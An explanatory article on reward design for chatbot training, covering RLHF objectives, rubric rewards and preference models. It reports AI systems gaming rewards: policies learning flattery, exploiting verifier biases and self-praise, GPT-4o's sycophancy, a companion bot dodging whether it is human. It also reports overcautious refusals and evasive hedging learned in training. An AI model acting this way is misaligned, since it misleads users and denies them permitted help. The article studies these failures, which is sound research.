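# Reward model design and the gap between training objectives and deployed chatbot behaviour

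## How a reward trains a chatbot, and where the gap can open

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that its developer has trained to answer people instead of merely continuing their text. Much of that training uses a reward, a number that a scoring system gives each reply, and changes the model so that replies with high numbers become more likely. Developers want the number to measure how helpful, truthful and safe a reply is, but nothing measures that directly. They therefore use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they want, such as a paid rater's preference, a user's thumbs-up, or whether a piece of code passes a test. Often the proxy is itself a trained model, called the reward model, which predicts how good people would judge a reply to be, and this prediction is used as the reward.

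The proxy and the intention agree often enough for the method to work. Where they differ, training follows the proxy, and users see behaviour that nobody intended. When a user asked an early chat model how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), the model declined to help harm processes "or any other living being". In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on chatbot training, Lambert attributes such refusals to both the training method and the developers' guidelines for its data.

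### From text predictor to chatbot

Pretraining gives the model its knowledge and fluency. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from the web, books and code, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens in total. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In *Lecture 1* of a course on the subject, Lambert gives a base model and a chatbot the same opening words, "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, continues with George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The chatbot, Tülu 3 405B, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

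Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model the answering format by having it imitate example answers. The classic account, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors, hired as labellers, wrote good answers to prompts, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. For each prompt, training raises the probability of the example answer, token by token.

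Writing such examples is slow, and most people can judge which of two poems is better even if they can't write a good one, so the next stage collects judgments. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second model, called the reward model, learned from these rankings to assign a single number to a reply, given its prompt.

Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to train the chatbot. At this stage the chatbot is called the policy, the field's word for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here, each action is a whole reply. The input consists only of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), with no human answers or labels. The policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step.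 Each episode consists of one prompt and one reply. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reply does not affect the next prompt, which is one way this set-up differs from a conversation.

Labellers preferred the replies of the full-size InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the replies of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

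Developers still follow this sequence, with more stages and more kinds of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training as SFT on ideal answers from people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning on signals from a variety of sources, whose relative weights shape the final behaviour. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese chat model, sets out the strengths and weaknesses of three such signals:

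- fixed rules are precise, but cover only what a rule can express
- reward models that return a score for the outcome are efficient and steady, but easier to exploit
- language models that act as evaluators resist exploitation better, but their scores vary more

In mathematics and programming, a checker can often determine whether an answer is right, and the result is used as the reward. This is called a verifiable reward. In several recipes from 2026, developers also train separate specialist models, then train one final model to match them all. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

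### The objective and its solution

In its standard form, the reinforcement-learning stage looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here r(x, y) is the reward for giving reply y to prompt x, and E[ ] is the average over prompts from the training set and replies that the policy writes. π₀ is the starting model, normally the one that came out of SFT. KL( π ‖ π₀ ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. It is the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's current probability and its starting probability, averaged over replies from the current policy. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the policy favours replies that the starting model would seldom give. β is a positive number, chosen by the developer, that sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving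 away from π₀.

The whole subtracted term is the KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only on replies like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse into giving a single high-scoring answer. The same objective applies whether the reward r comes from human preferences or automatic checkers (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026).

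For any one prompt the best policy has an exact formula, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Write the objective as a sum over replies, add the constraint that the probabilities sum to one (with a multiplier λ), and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β · ( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

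Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) over all replies. In words: multiply each reply's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescale everything so that the total is one. The objective is strictly concave, a hill with one summit, so no other policy does as well.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model has two possible replies. The frank one starts with probability 0.7 and has reward 1.0. The flattering one starts at 0.3 and has reward 1.5, because raters enjoyed reading it. At β = 0.5 the multipliers are exp(2) ≈ 7.39 for the frank reply and exp(3) ≈ 20.09 for the flattering one. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 5.17 and 6.03, and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the flattering reply a probability of 6.03 / 11.20, or about 54%. At β = 0.25 the multipliers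 become exp(4) ≈ 54.6 and exp(6) ≈ 403.4, and the flattering reply's probability rises to 76%.

The policy does not flatter every time because the added penalty would exceed the added reward. At β = 0.5, constant flattery would bring an average reward of 1.5 and a penalty of about 0.60, for a net of 0.90. The untouched model nets 1.15, and the mixture with 54% flattery nets 1.21, the most any policy can reach.

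Suppose the developer, with time to read both replies carefully, would have scored the frank one 1.0 and the flattering one 0.5.

| Policy | Share of flattering replies | Average reward | Average value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| β = 0.5 | 54% | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| β = 0.25 | 76% | 1.38 | 0.62 |
| β = 0.1 | 98% | 1.49 | 0.51 |

The reward rises from row to row of the table while the value falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the true value of a reply minus its reward. The gap here is zero for the frank reply and −1.0 for the flattering one. The survey defines a reward as misspecified when it ranks replies in a different order from the true objective. If the reward ranks the replies to a prompt as the developer would, the formula cannot lower their average value,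 however small β is, because it shifts probability only from worse replies to better ones. The value falls in the table because the reward reverses that ranking, and a smaller β makes the fall larger.

Under the formula, adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt changes nothing, as Rafailov and colleagues show, so only the differences between the replies' rewards matter. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. A reply that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so the starting model could already produce the flattery in the example, and training made it common.

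Rafailov and colleagues also inverted the formula. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on pairs of replies in which the better one is labelled, without a separate reward model. It has the same optimum, so labels that favour flattery still push the policy towards flattery.

A real model has far too many possible replies for anyone to add up Z, so training works from samples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the solution as an idealised calculation that explains the form of the objective. Some developers have also dropped the penalty. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and recent Kimi models leave it out, as do many others for reasoning and for agents (models that use tools over many steps). As β approaches zero, the formula approaches a policy that always gives the highest-scoring reply. Actual runs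 need not go that far, partly because reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to settle on solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty. Lambert adds that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation, where the proxy keeps rising while real quality falls. That is a fair reason to drop the penalty for mathematics or code, but a weaker one for advice on a business plan, where little can be checked automatically.

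### Four places where behaviour can part from intention

Between what a developer wants and what a user meets, the gap can open at four points.

1. The written objective omits something: Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness first during training, although in the final evaluation they gave priority to truthfulness and harmlessness, which they said they really cared about.
2. The reward measures the objective badly: InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of labellers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, on a task where the training labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.
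3. Optimisation exploits the errors: training shifts probability towards whatever replies the reward overrates, including unusual ones that the reward model rarely saw and scores unreliably.
4. What the model learned carries over unexpectedly to real use, where the requests, the users and the length of the conversation may all differ from training.

Exploitation of errors is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does poorly on new ones. Lambert explains that an over-optimised policy does get better at earning reward, on new prompts as well as old, but the reward was never quite the right measure. Training on more prompts of the same kind would not fix this. He also considers it an open question which errors in the chain cause which of the faults that users notice, so a list like this one can only help readers decide where to look for a cause.

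### The wrong reward, or the wrong lesson

For repairs, a cruder distinction matters more: whether the developer rewarded the wrong thing or the model failed to learn what the developer rewarded. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish the objective designers intend, the one they build into training, and the one that best describes what the finished system does. A mismatch between the intended objective and the training objective is specification gaming, which includes omissions, poor measurement and the exploitation of either. A mismatch between the training objective and the system's behaviour is goal misgeneralisation, which can occur even if every reward in training was correct.

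A small computer game from the same paper shows goal misgeneralisation in a pure form. An agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point when a monster catches it. Shields protect it but earn no points. The researchers trained the agent on rounds of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were valuable, then tested it on rounds of 200 steps. By the later part of a round, the agent had often destroyed every monster, yet it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Training on rounds of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem with no change to the reward. More varied training would not help the policy in the business plan example, because there the reward itself ranks flattery highest.

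The cause of a failure is harder to diagnose in chatbots. InstructGPT gave detailed tips to a user who wanted to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Shah and colleagues suggest that training may have contained few harmful requests, in which case "give an informative answer" fitted the training data just as well as the intended goal of informing people only when it is safe. But the labellers had instructions to put helpfulness first. They may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model learned what it was rewarded for. One of the InstructGPT researchers guessed that labellers had been divided over such answers, and Shah and colleagues left the case undecided. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the two failures can also combine, when a model learns a minor trick from a flawed reward and then generalises it into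 something worse.

Good behaviour in training is not enough to establish what a model has learned, either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives a programming example. Researchers make a model believe that its grader rewards one way of writing a loop, and the model starts to write loops that way. It may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that the user also wants loops written that way. To tell which, the researchers make the model believe that the grader rewards one thing while users or developers want another, and then observe which the model does.

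## Turning intentions into a reward: formulas, guidelines, rules and rubrics

A reward turns somebody's idea of a good reply into a number. Developers of conversational systems first did this with formulas, later with instructions for paid raters, and more recently with rules and criteria for another model to apply.

### Formulas for a good conversation

In the mid-2010s a typical research chatbot learned by imitating dialogue from film subtitles. It answered almost anything with "I don't know", and two copies talking to each other soon got stuck repeating themselves. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, tried to cure both faults with a reward made of three terms:

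r = 0.25 · r₁ + 0.25 · r₂ + 0.5 · r₃

- r₁, ease of answering, is high when the other speaker is unlikely to come back with one of eight dull phrases, such as "I have no idea"
- r₂, information flow, is high when a turn differs from the same speaker's previous turn
- r₃, coherence, is high when the reply is probable given the conversation so far, and the preceding turn is probable given the reply

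Two copies of the model held simulated conversations of up to five turns, and training made turns that led to a high total reward more probable. In tests, the model's conversations lasted an average of 4.48 turns before they became dull or repetitive, compared with 2.68 for a model that only imitated subtitles. Human judges preferred the new model's conversations 72% of the time and those of a model built on the coherence measure alone 12% of the time. For single replies, the split was only 40% to 36%.

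The formula left out truth, among other things. When asked whether it played football, the coherence-only model answered no, while the new one answered that it loved football. The second term compares a turn only with the speaker's previous one, so some conversations repeated in longer cycles, with a speaker asking for a name, then an age, then the name again. That term also grows without limit as two turns become less alike, which rewards the model for changing the subject. The researchers saw it drift to less relevant topics. Li and colleagues conceded that no hand-written function could cover everything that matters in a conversation, and that rewards from real people would be better.

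Microsoft had a simpler target for XiaoIce, a companion chatbot launched in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) treats chat as a decision problem in which the reward is the expected number of conversation turns per session, which averaged 23 for XiaoIce. The developers knew this measure is easy to game, since a bot can prolong a chat by saying "I don't understand, what do you mean?" They argued that few people return to a bot like that, so they averaged over millions of users and periods of one to six months. By the same argument, booking a ticket quickly shortens the current session but gives the user a reason to come back.

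Averaging over a long period protects against tricks that annoy people, but not against conversations that people enjoy and that do them no good, because a turn counts the same whether or not it helps the user. In a sample dialogue, a new user asks XiaoIce whether it is human, and it replies that he will know after chatting with it more. A plain "no" would have been more honest, but the measure doesn't account for honesty.

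Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, looked for the reward in people's reactions. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots, then computed seven quantities from the text and added them up with nearly equal weights:

| What earned reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| The bot asks a question | 0.157 |
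| The user laughs (each "ha" counts) | 0.153 |
| The user writes many words | 0.148 |
| The user's message has positive sentiment | 0.142 |
| The user's mood improves during the conversation | 0.142 |
| The bot's reply is close in meaning to the user's message | 0.138 |
| The conversation is long | 0.120 |

The first of these rewards depends only on what the bot says, giving it half a point for a question word and half for a question mark. A bot trained without a KL penalty asked a question in every turn and filled each turn to its limit of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The penalty kept the language plausible, and bots trained with it became polite and cheerful. People reacted more positively to them than to the original model, but did not rate their conversations any better. Jaques and colleagues concluded that their rewards did not fully cover what makes a conversation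 good. Sentiment was the most useful reward. A bot trained on it alone received higher ratings than one trained on users' explicit votes, which were too rare to teach it much.

### Instructions for the people who judge

When people judge the replies, developers put their intentions into the guidelines those people follow. InstructGPT's labellers had two sets of guidelines, which put helpfulness first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues explain that using the evaluation order in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse. They left that for later work because applications differ in how much risk they can tolerate, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse innocent requests.

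The difference matters because only the training labels shape the reward. The final evaluation could expose a conflict between helping and avoiding harm, but by then the model had already learned from labels that followed the opposite priority. The evaluation could also easily miss the conflict, because on most requests the helpful reply is also truthful and harmless, so both sets of guidelines favour it. Labellers did flag harmful advice, but such flags were too rare on customers' prompts to show a significant difference between models. A high overall preference rate is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves when the two orders of priority favour different replies.

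Under the evaluation guidelines, labellers were to rate a reply higher if it was much more helpful than the alternative and only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes areas such as medicine, law or lending. In borderline cases, they were to choose the reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help.

A sensible instruction can still produce a fault when a model learns from it. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately, and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from instructing labellers to reward humility about what one knows. Labellers may have favoured hedged answers in general, and the reward model learned that preference.

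Anthropic had a similar experience. The crowdworkers who judged its early assistant rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the assistant learned to dodge controversial questions, sometimes for the rest of the conversation. In a later comparison of models, the company told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) says this instruction is why the assistant trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness did not score further ahead of the one trained for helpfulness alone. The new guidelines had changed how the models were scored as well as the behaviour the company wanted from them.

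### From single rules to a constitution

DeepMind split the guidelines for Sparrow, a research chatbot that answered questions with evidence from web searches, into 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave each rater one rule and asked them to try to get the model to break it in conversation. The rater then recorded whether it had. The researchers used these records to train a rule reward model, which predicts whether a reply breaks a given rule. They also trained a preference reward model on other raters' choices of the best of several replies, and used both models in reinforcement learning.

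Under this deliberate probing, Sparrow broke the rule in question in 8% of conversations. Raters did not always agree on whether it had broken a rule, and the researchers describe the rules as a test set that would need much expansion before real use. Because each rule applies to one reply at a time, the method also could not address harm from biases that show only across thousands of replies, each acceptable by itself. Glaese and colleagues found that their training could make such biases worse even as rule-following improved.

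Sparrow still needed people to judge every violation. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published three months later, replaced them with a model for everything to do with harm. Bai and colleagues used about ten principles, which they had chosen in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and proceeded in these steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harm. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it names an app for the job.
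2. The same model criticises its answer according to a principle drawn at random, then rewrites it. This can happen several times, with a new principle each time.
3. The final versions become the example answers for SFT.
4. The new model writes two replies to each harmful prompt, and a model chooses between them according to a principle.
5. A preference model, which plays the part of the reward model, learns from these choices, mixed with human judgments of helpfulness.
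6. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot against the preference model.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for harm. It also explained its refusals instead of giving evasive answers. But the principles affect the last step of training only indirectly, because the policy is trained on a score from a model that learned from another model's interpretation of them. The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues describes the target of such training as a compression of one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

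*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested how detailed the principles need to be by comparing a constitution aimed at particular bad traits with the single principle "do what's best for humanity". On measures such as toxicity and unethical advice, a chatbot trained on the general principle was about as harmless as one trained on principles that targeted those problems. So a grading model can infer much that a short text doesn't state, but the developer can then no longer tell from the text what the grader will reward.

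### Rubrics, and how models game them

More recent methods often skip the trained preference model. In a rule-based reward, a program or a grading model checks each reply against stated conditions, and a formula combines the results into a number. A simple program is enough to check a length limit or a required format. Rubric rewards apply the same idea to open-ended questions in medicine, science or writing, usually with separate criteria for each prompt.

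*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula for a rubric-based reward. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something the reply should have and negative for something it should avoid. A grading model, called the verifier, decides whether each one is present in the reply. Ignoring signs, the reward is the total weight of the good things present and the bad things avoided, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

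A user might ask whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets. The rubric might give 5 points for mentioning the risk to the kidneys, 3 for suggesting a pharmacist, and −2 for recommending a dose without asking about medical history. A reply that mentions the kidney risk, omits the pharmacist and recommends no dose scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. Adding a sentence that suggests a pharmacist raises the score to 1.0. Adding a false statement about another drug doesn't affect the score, because no criterion covers it.

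Such a reward can fail because the verifier misapplies the rubric or because the rubric is incomplete. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, wanted to separate these two causes. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and others used a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same replies by the same rubrics.

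With the cheap verifier, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's scores soon levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as satisfied by the policy and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

| Verifier used in training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, medicine | The same, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
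| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weaker verifier's errors fell into three groups of similar size. It accepted replies that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, credited points that a reply had only implied, or mistook a mention of the general topic for the specific claim. The stronger verifier made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger verifier was still improving at the end of training.

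A panel of leading models is expensive to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They had it write replies with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable the policy made those replies when the rubric was removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising to the end or nearly to the end.

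Better verification did not fix the incomplete rubrics. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's reply on 78.4% when asked for an overall judgment without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

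In a sample of 12,956 rubric criteria, those about what a reply should contain made up 90.2% of the weight, and those about correctness or things to avoid made up 8.6%. The formula allows negative weights, but the datasets contained none. A rubric writer can list the facts and warnings that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways it could be wrong or long-winded. In line with this weighting, the trained model wrote longer replies with more claims, including more false ones.

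The study did not vary the balance of criteria, so it cannot prove that the imbalance caused the decline. Each configuration had a single training run, and all the judges were language models. But such judges tend to favour long answers, which makes their choice of the shorter ones without a rubric more convincing.

In a second, more tightly controlled experiment on the verifier's side of the problem, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a grader, as reported in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The training reward was an ordinary rubric score plus 0.5 whenever the reply showed a chosen trait, such as praising itself or using certain words. In six of eight set-ups, the policy learned to earn the bonus, and its training reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell. A model trained on health questions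 without a planted bias improved from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench, but with a bonus for self-praise it fell from 42.8 to 36.1.

The policy exploited some biases much sooner than others. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the favoured words after 116 training steps and self-praise after 478. Early in training, the favoured words had appeared slightly more often in good replies than in bad ones, while self-praise had appeared more often in bad ones. The likely reason for the gap is that training reinforces traits that accompany good work. If so, a policy will first exploit the biases towards traits most closely associated with good replies.

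Proposed remedies address different parts of this problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) changes one line of the reward function so that the rubric score is no longer a fixed target, which makes it harder to score well with a standard template. Before training begins, *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates how a policy might game a rubric, then repairs the defects this exposes. Unlike *Rubric Dropout*, it can supply a penalty that nobody wrote, provided that the simulation finds the trick the real policy will later use.

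### Behaviour documents

Developers of the large public chatbots also publish general guidelines for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents cover far more than a rubric for one prompt, but a person or, usually, a model still has to judge whether a given reply fits them. That judgment can then serve as a reward.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the reward signals used to train ChatGPT include correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. It did not give their weights, so readers of the Model Spec know what behaviour OpenAI wants but not how much the reward depends on it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when a GPT-4o update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. This is one reason developers test whether models follow such documents as well as training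 models on them.

### Adding rewards up or setting a limit

A developer who uses several reward signals has to decide what happens when they disagree. One option is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Another is a constraint, which maximizes one score while keeping another above a limit.

Suppose a user wants to stop taking sleeping pills after a year, and the model has three possible replies. Each has a helpfulness score (h) and a safety score (s), both between 0 and 1. The developer can either maximise 0.6h + 0.4s, or maximise h among replies with s of at least 0.80.

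| Reply | h | s | 0.6h + 0.4s | s at least 0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact schedule for cutting the dose | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.79 | no |
| How tapering works, and advice to agree a schedule with the doctor | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.76 | yes |
| A refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.46 | yes |

The weighted sum selects the exact schedule because its extra helpfulness outweighs the lost safety. The constraint rules out the schedule and selects the explanation of tapering instead.

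The developer could get the same choice from a weighted sum by lowering the weight on helpfulness to 0.5, which gives the schedule 0.75 and the explanation 0.775. But the same weight has to apply to every prompt. Suppose that on another question the risky reply scores 1.00 for helpfulness and 0.50 for safety, and the careful one 0.55 and 0.85. At equal weights the risky reply again scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. If the developer keeps lowering the weight to fix such cases, the refusal scores highest on the first question once the weight drops below 0.2.

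Constraints have problems too. If the minimum safety score is 0.80, a very helpful reply that scores 0.79 loses to a nearly useless one that scores 0.80, though the scores are estimates and the difference may be noise. Extra safety above the minimum adds no reward. It also matters whether the minimum applies to each reply or to the average. If 60% of replies score 1.00 and 40% score 0.55, the average is 0.82, so a policy can meet the minimum on average while giving risky advice to two users in five.

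A limit on the average safety score is closely related to a weighted sum. Training can enforce the limit by adding the safety score to the reward with a weight that rises while the policy falls short of the limit and drops when the policy more than meets it. The developer therefore chooses the limit instead of setting the weight by hand.

The formulas of the 2010s were weighted sums, and so is the rubric reward. Constitutional AI combined its goals at an earlier stage, in the training data. It trained one preference model on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness, so the balance between the two goals depended on the mix of labels. InstructGPT's evaluation guidelines were more like a constraint, because extra helpfulness could make up for a slight loss of truthfulness or harmlessness but not for a serious one.

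In a summed reward, a signal's influence depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight, so a weight of 0.5 does not give it half the influence if its scores vary much more or less than the others'. Adding a signal also changes the balance among the existing ones. Meta had to consider this when it gave weight to a prediction of users' Love reactions, and OpenAI believes it contributed to the trouble with GPT-4o.

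### Written rules against learned preferences

The first argument for writing rules down is that people can read them. Bai and colleagues point out that training on human feedback uses tens of thousands of labels, and that nobody can summarise their combined effect, even when the labels are public. People who had no part in the training can debate a list of ten principles. Such a list is also easier to correct, because a model can relabel the data when the developer changes a principle, whereas changing the guidelines for human labellers means paying people to judge again. Because Sparrow's rules were separate, researchers could also see which one the model was breaking.

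On the other side, people comparing two replies react to things that no list mentions, such as an answer that rambles, or one that touches on every topic in the question but misses its point. The Scale AI experiment, which used models as judges, supports this argument. The same three judges reversed their verdict when they no longer had to follow the rubric, and they then marked replies down largely for faults the rubric didn't mention.

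However, unwritten preferences include unwanted ones. Nobody at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to reward evasiveness, and OpenAI did not want its labellers to favour hedging about pumpkins. Those faults were noticed only in the finished models' behaviour, whereas anyone can find an imbalance like the one in the medical rubrics by counting the criteria before training. Written rules therefore look like the better choice for requirements that a developer can name and a grader can check reliably, but they have not replaced a judgment of the whole reply as a measure of overall quality. Including that judgment in the reward would cover some of what a rubric omits, but would also expose the judgment to the same optimisation pressure. The rubric-free judges in the Scale AI study only evaluated the policy, so it had no chance to learn what they favoured.

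## Learning a reward model from comparisons

A rubric rewards only the qualities its writers thought to include. When a reward model is learned from comparisons, people instead choose the better of two whole replies, and the model learns to predict their choices.

### Collecting the pairs

The developer gives the current chatbot a prompt, samples two or more replies and asks a person which is better. Many interfaces offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually reduce the answer to one chosen reply and one rejected reply. Ranking more than two replies yields several pairs at once. InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine replies to a prompt, which gave up to 36 pairs.

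Developers can label some pairs without a human judge. For example, if a user wants a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, the developer can generate one poem with that instruction and one without it, and label the first as chosen.

"Chosen" means only that a reply was better than the alternative. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the two replies may both be wrong and the comparison can still be useful for training. He also recommends collecting pairs from the family of models about to be trained, because models write differently and the reward model will have to judge replies from this one. Meta found that reward models go out of date as the chatbot changes, so developers have to keep paying for new comparisons. Lambert considers a data contract of about $500,000 small. Many new projects replace human data with labels from AI models or use someone else's published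 reward model. Several of the studies below used the open Skywork reward models, which are among the best known.

### From pairs to scores

The reward model usually starts as a copy of a chat model, with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of the next token. To train it, developers need a formula that connects two scores with one choice. They take it from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things by paired comparison. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a paper on testing reward models, give the standard version. If two replies to the same prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

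P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( r₂ − r₁ ) )

Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

loss = log( 1 + exp( r_rejected − r_chosen ) )

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the choice the person actually made.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the reward model scores reply A at 1.2 and reply B at 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. The loss is about 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. The size of the gradient on each score equals the predicted probability of the choice the rater did not make, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so labels the model gave a low probability change it most.

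The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to both changes neither the prediction nor the loss, so comparison data can't determine the general level of the scores for a prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) says that comparisons identify the reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt. If an answer about carpet scores 1.2 and a poem written for a different prompt scores 3.0, the poem isn't necessarily better, and neither reply is necessarily good. This doesn't affect the ideal policy, which also depends only on differences within a prompt. It can mislead anyone who compares raw scores across prompts or treats a fixed score as the mark of an acceptable reply.

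The difference between two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people choose one over the other. If 99 people in 100 prefer a slightly tidier layout, the tidier reply scores log 99, or about 4.6, higher. If 73 in 100 notice that a reply recommends a dangerous dose and choose the safe one, the safe reply scores only about 1.0 higher. The fitted score reflects how reliably people choose a reply, but it is then used in reinforcement learning as a measure of how good the reply is.

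### One score for many people

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each reply has the same score for everybody and that people's choices differ only because of random noise. It also assumes that the share of people who prefer A to B and the share who prefer B to C determine the share who prefer A to C. If the first two are both 73%, the third must be 88%.

Disagreement between annotators is often not random. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two datasets with several labels per pair and reported that annotators diverged on more than 30% of the examples, mostly because of personal taste rather than mistakes. For example, one annotator might prefer a response that gives only a recipe, while another might prefer one that also explains why the dough has to rest.

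Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer the short recipe. If the developer keeps every label, the fitted lead is log(60/40), or about 0.41, which records the split correctly. Many developers keep only the majority verdict and discard the other 40 votes. Reward models trained that way predict a decisive preference even on pairs that divide people. But even when the developer keeps every label, optimizing the policy can exaggerate the split. If the starting model writes both kinds of recipe equally often, a lead of 0.41 at β = 0.1 gives the short one a probability of 98% in the best policy, so nearly everyone gets the kind of recipe that 60% preferred.

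Disagreement among labellers also limits a reward model's measured accuracy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on 72.6% of pairs. A reward model that always picked the majority's favourite would therefore match a single labeller's choice between 73% and 84% of the time. It would be 73% if labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 84% if they divided in the same proportion on every pair. An accuracy of 70% may therefore be close to the best available. Raters can also agree on the worse reply, because they share a preference for replies that agree with them and often can't check whether an answer is right.

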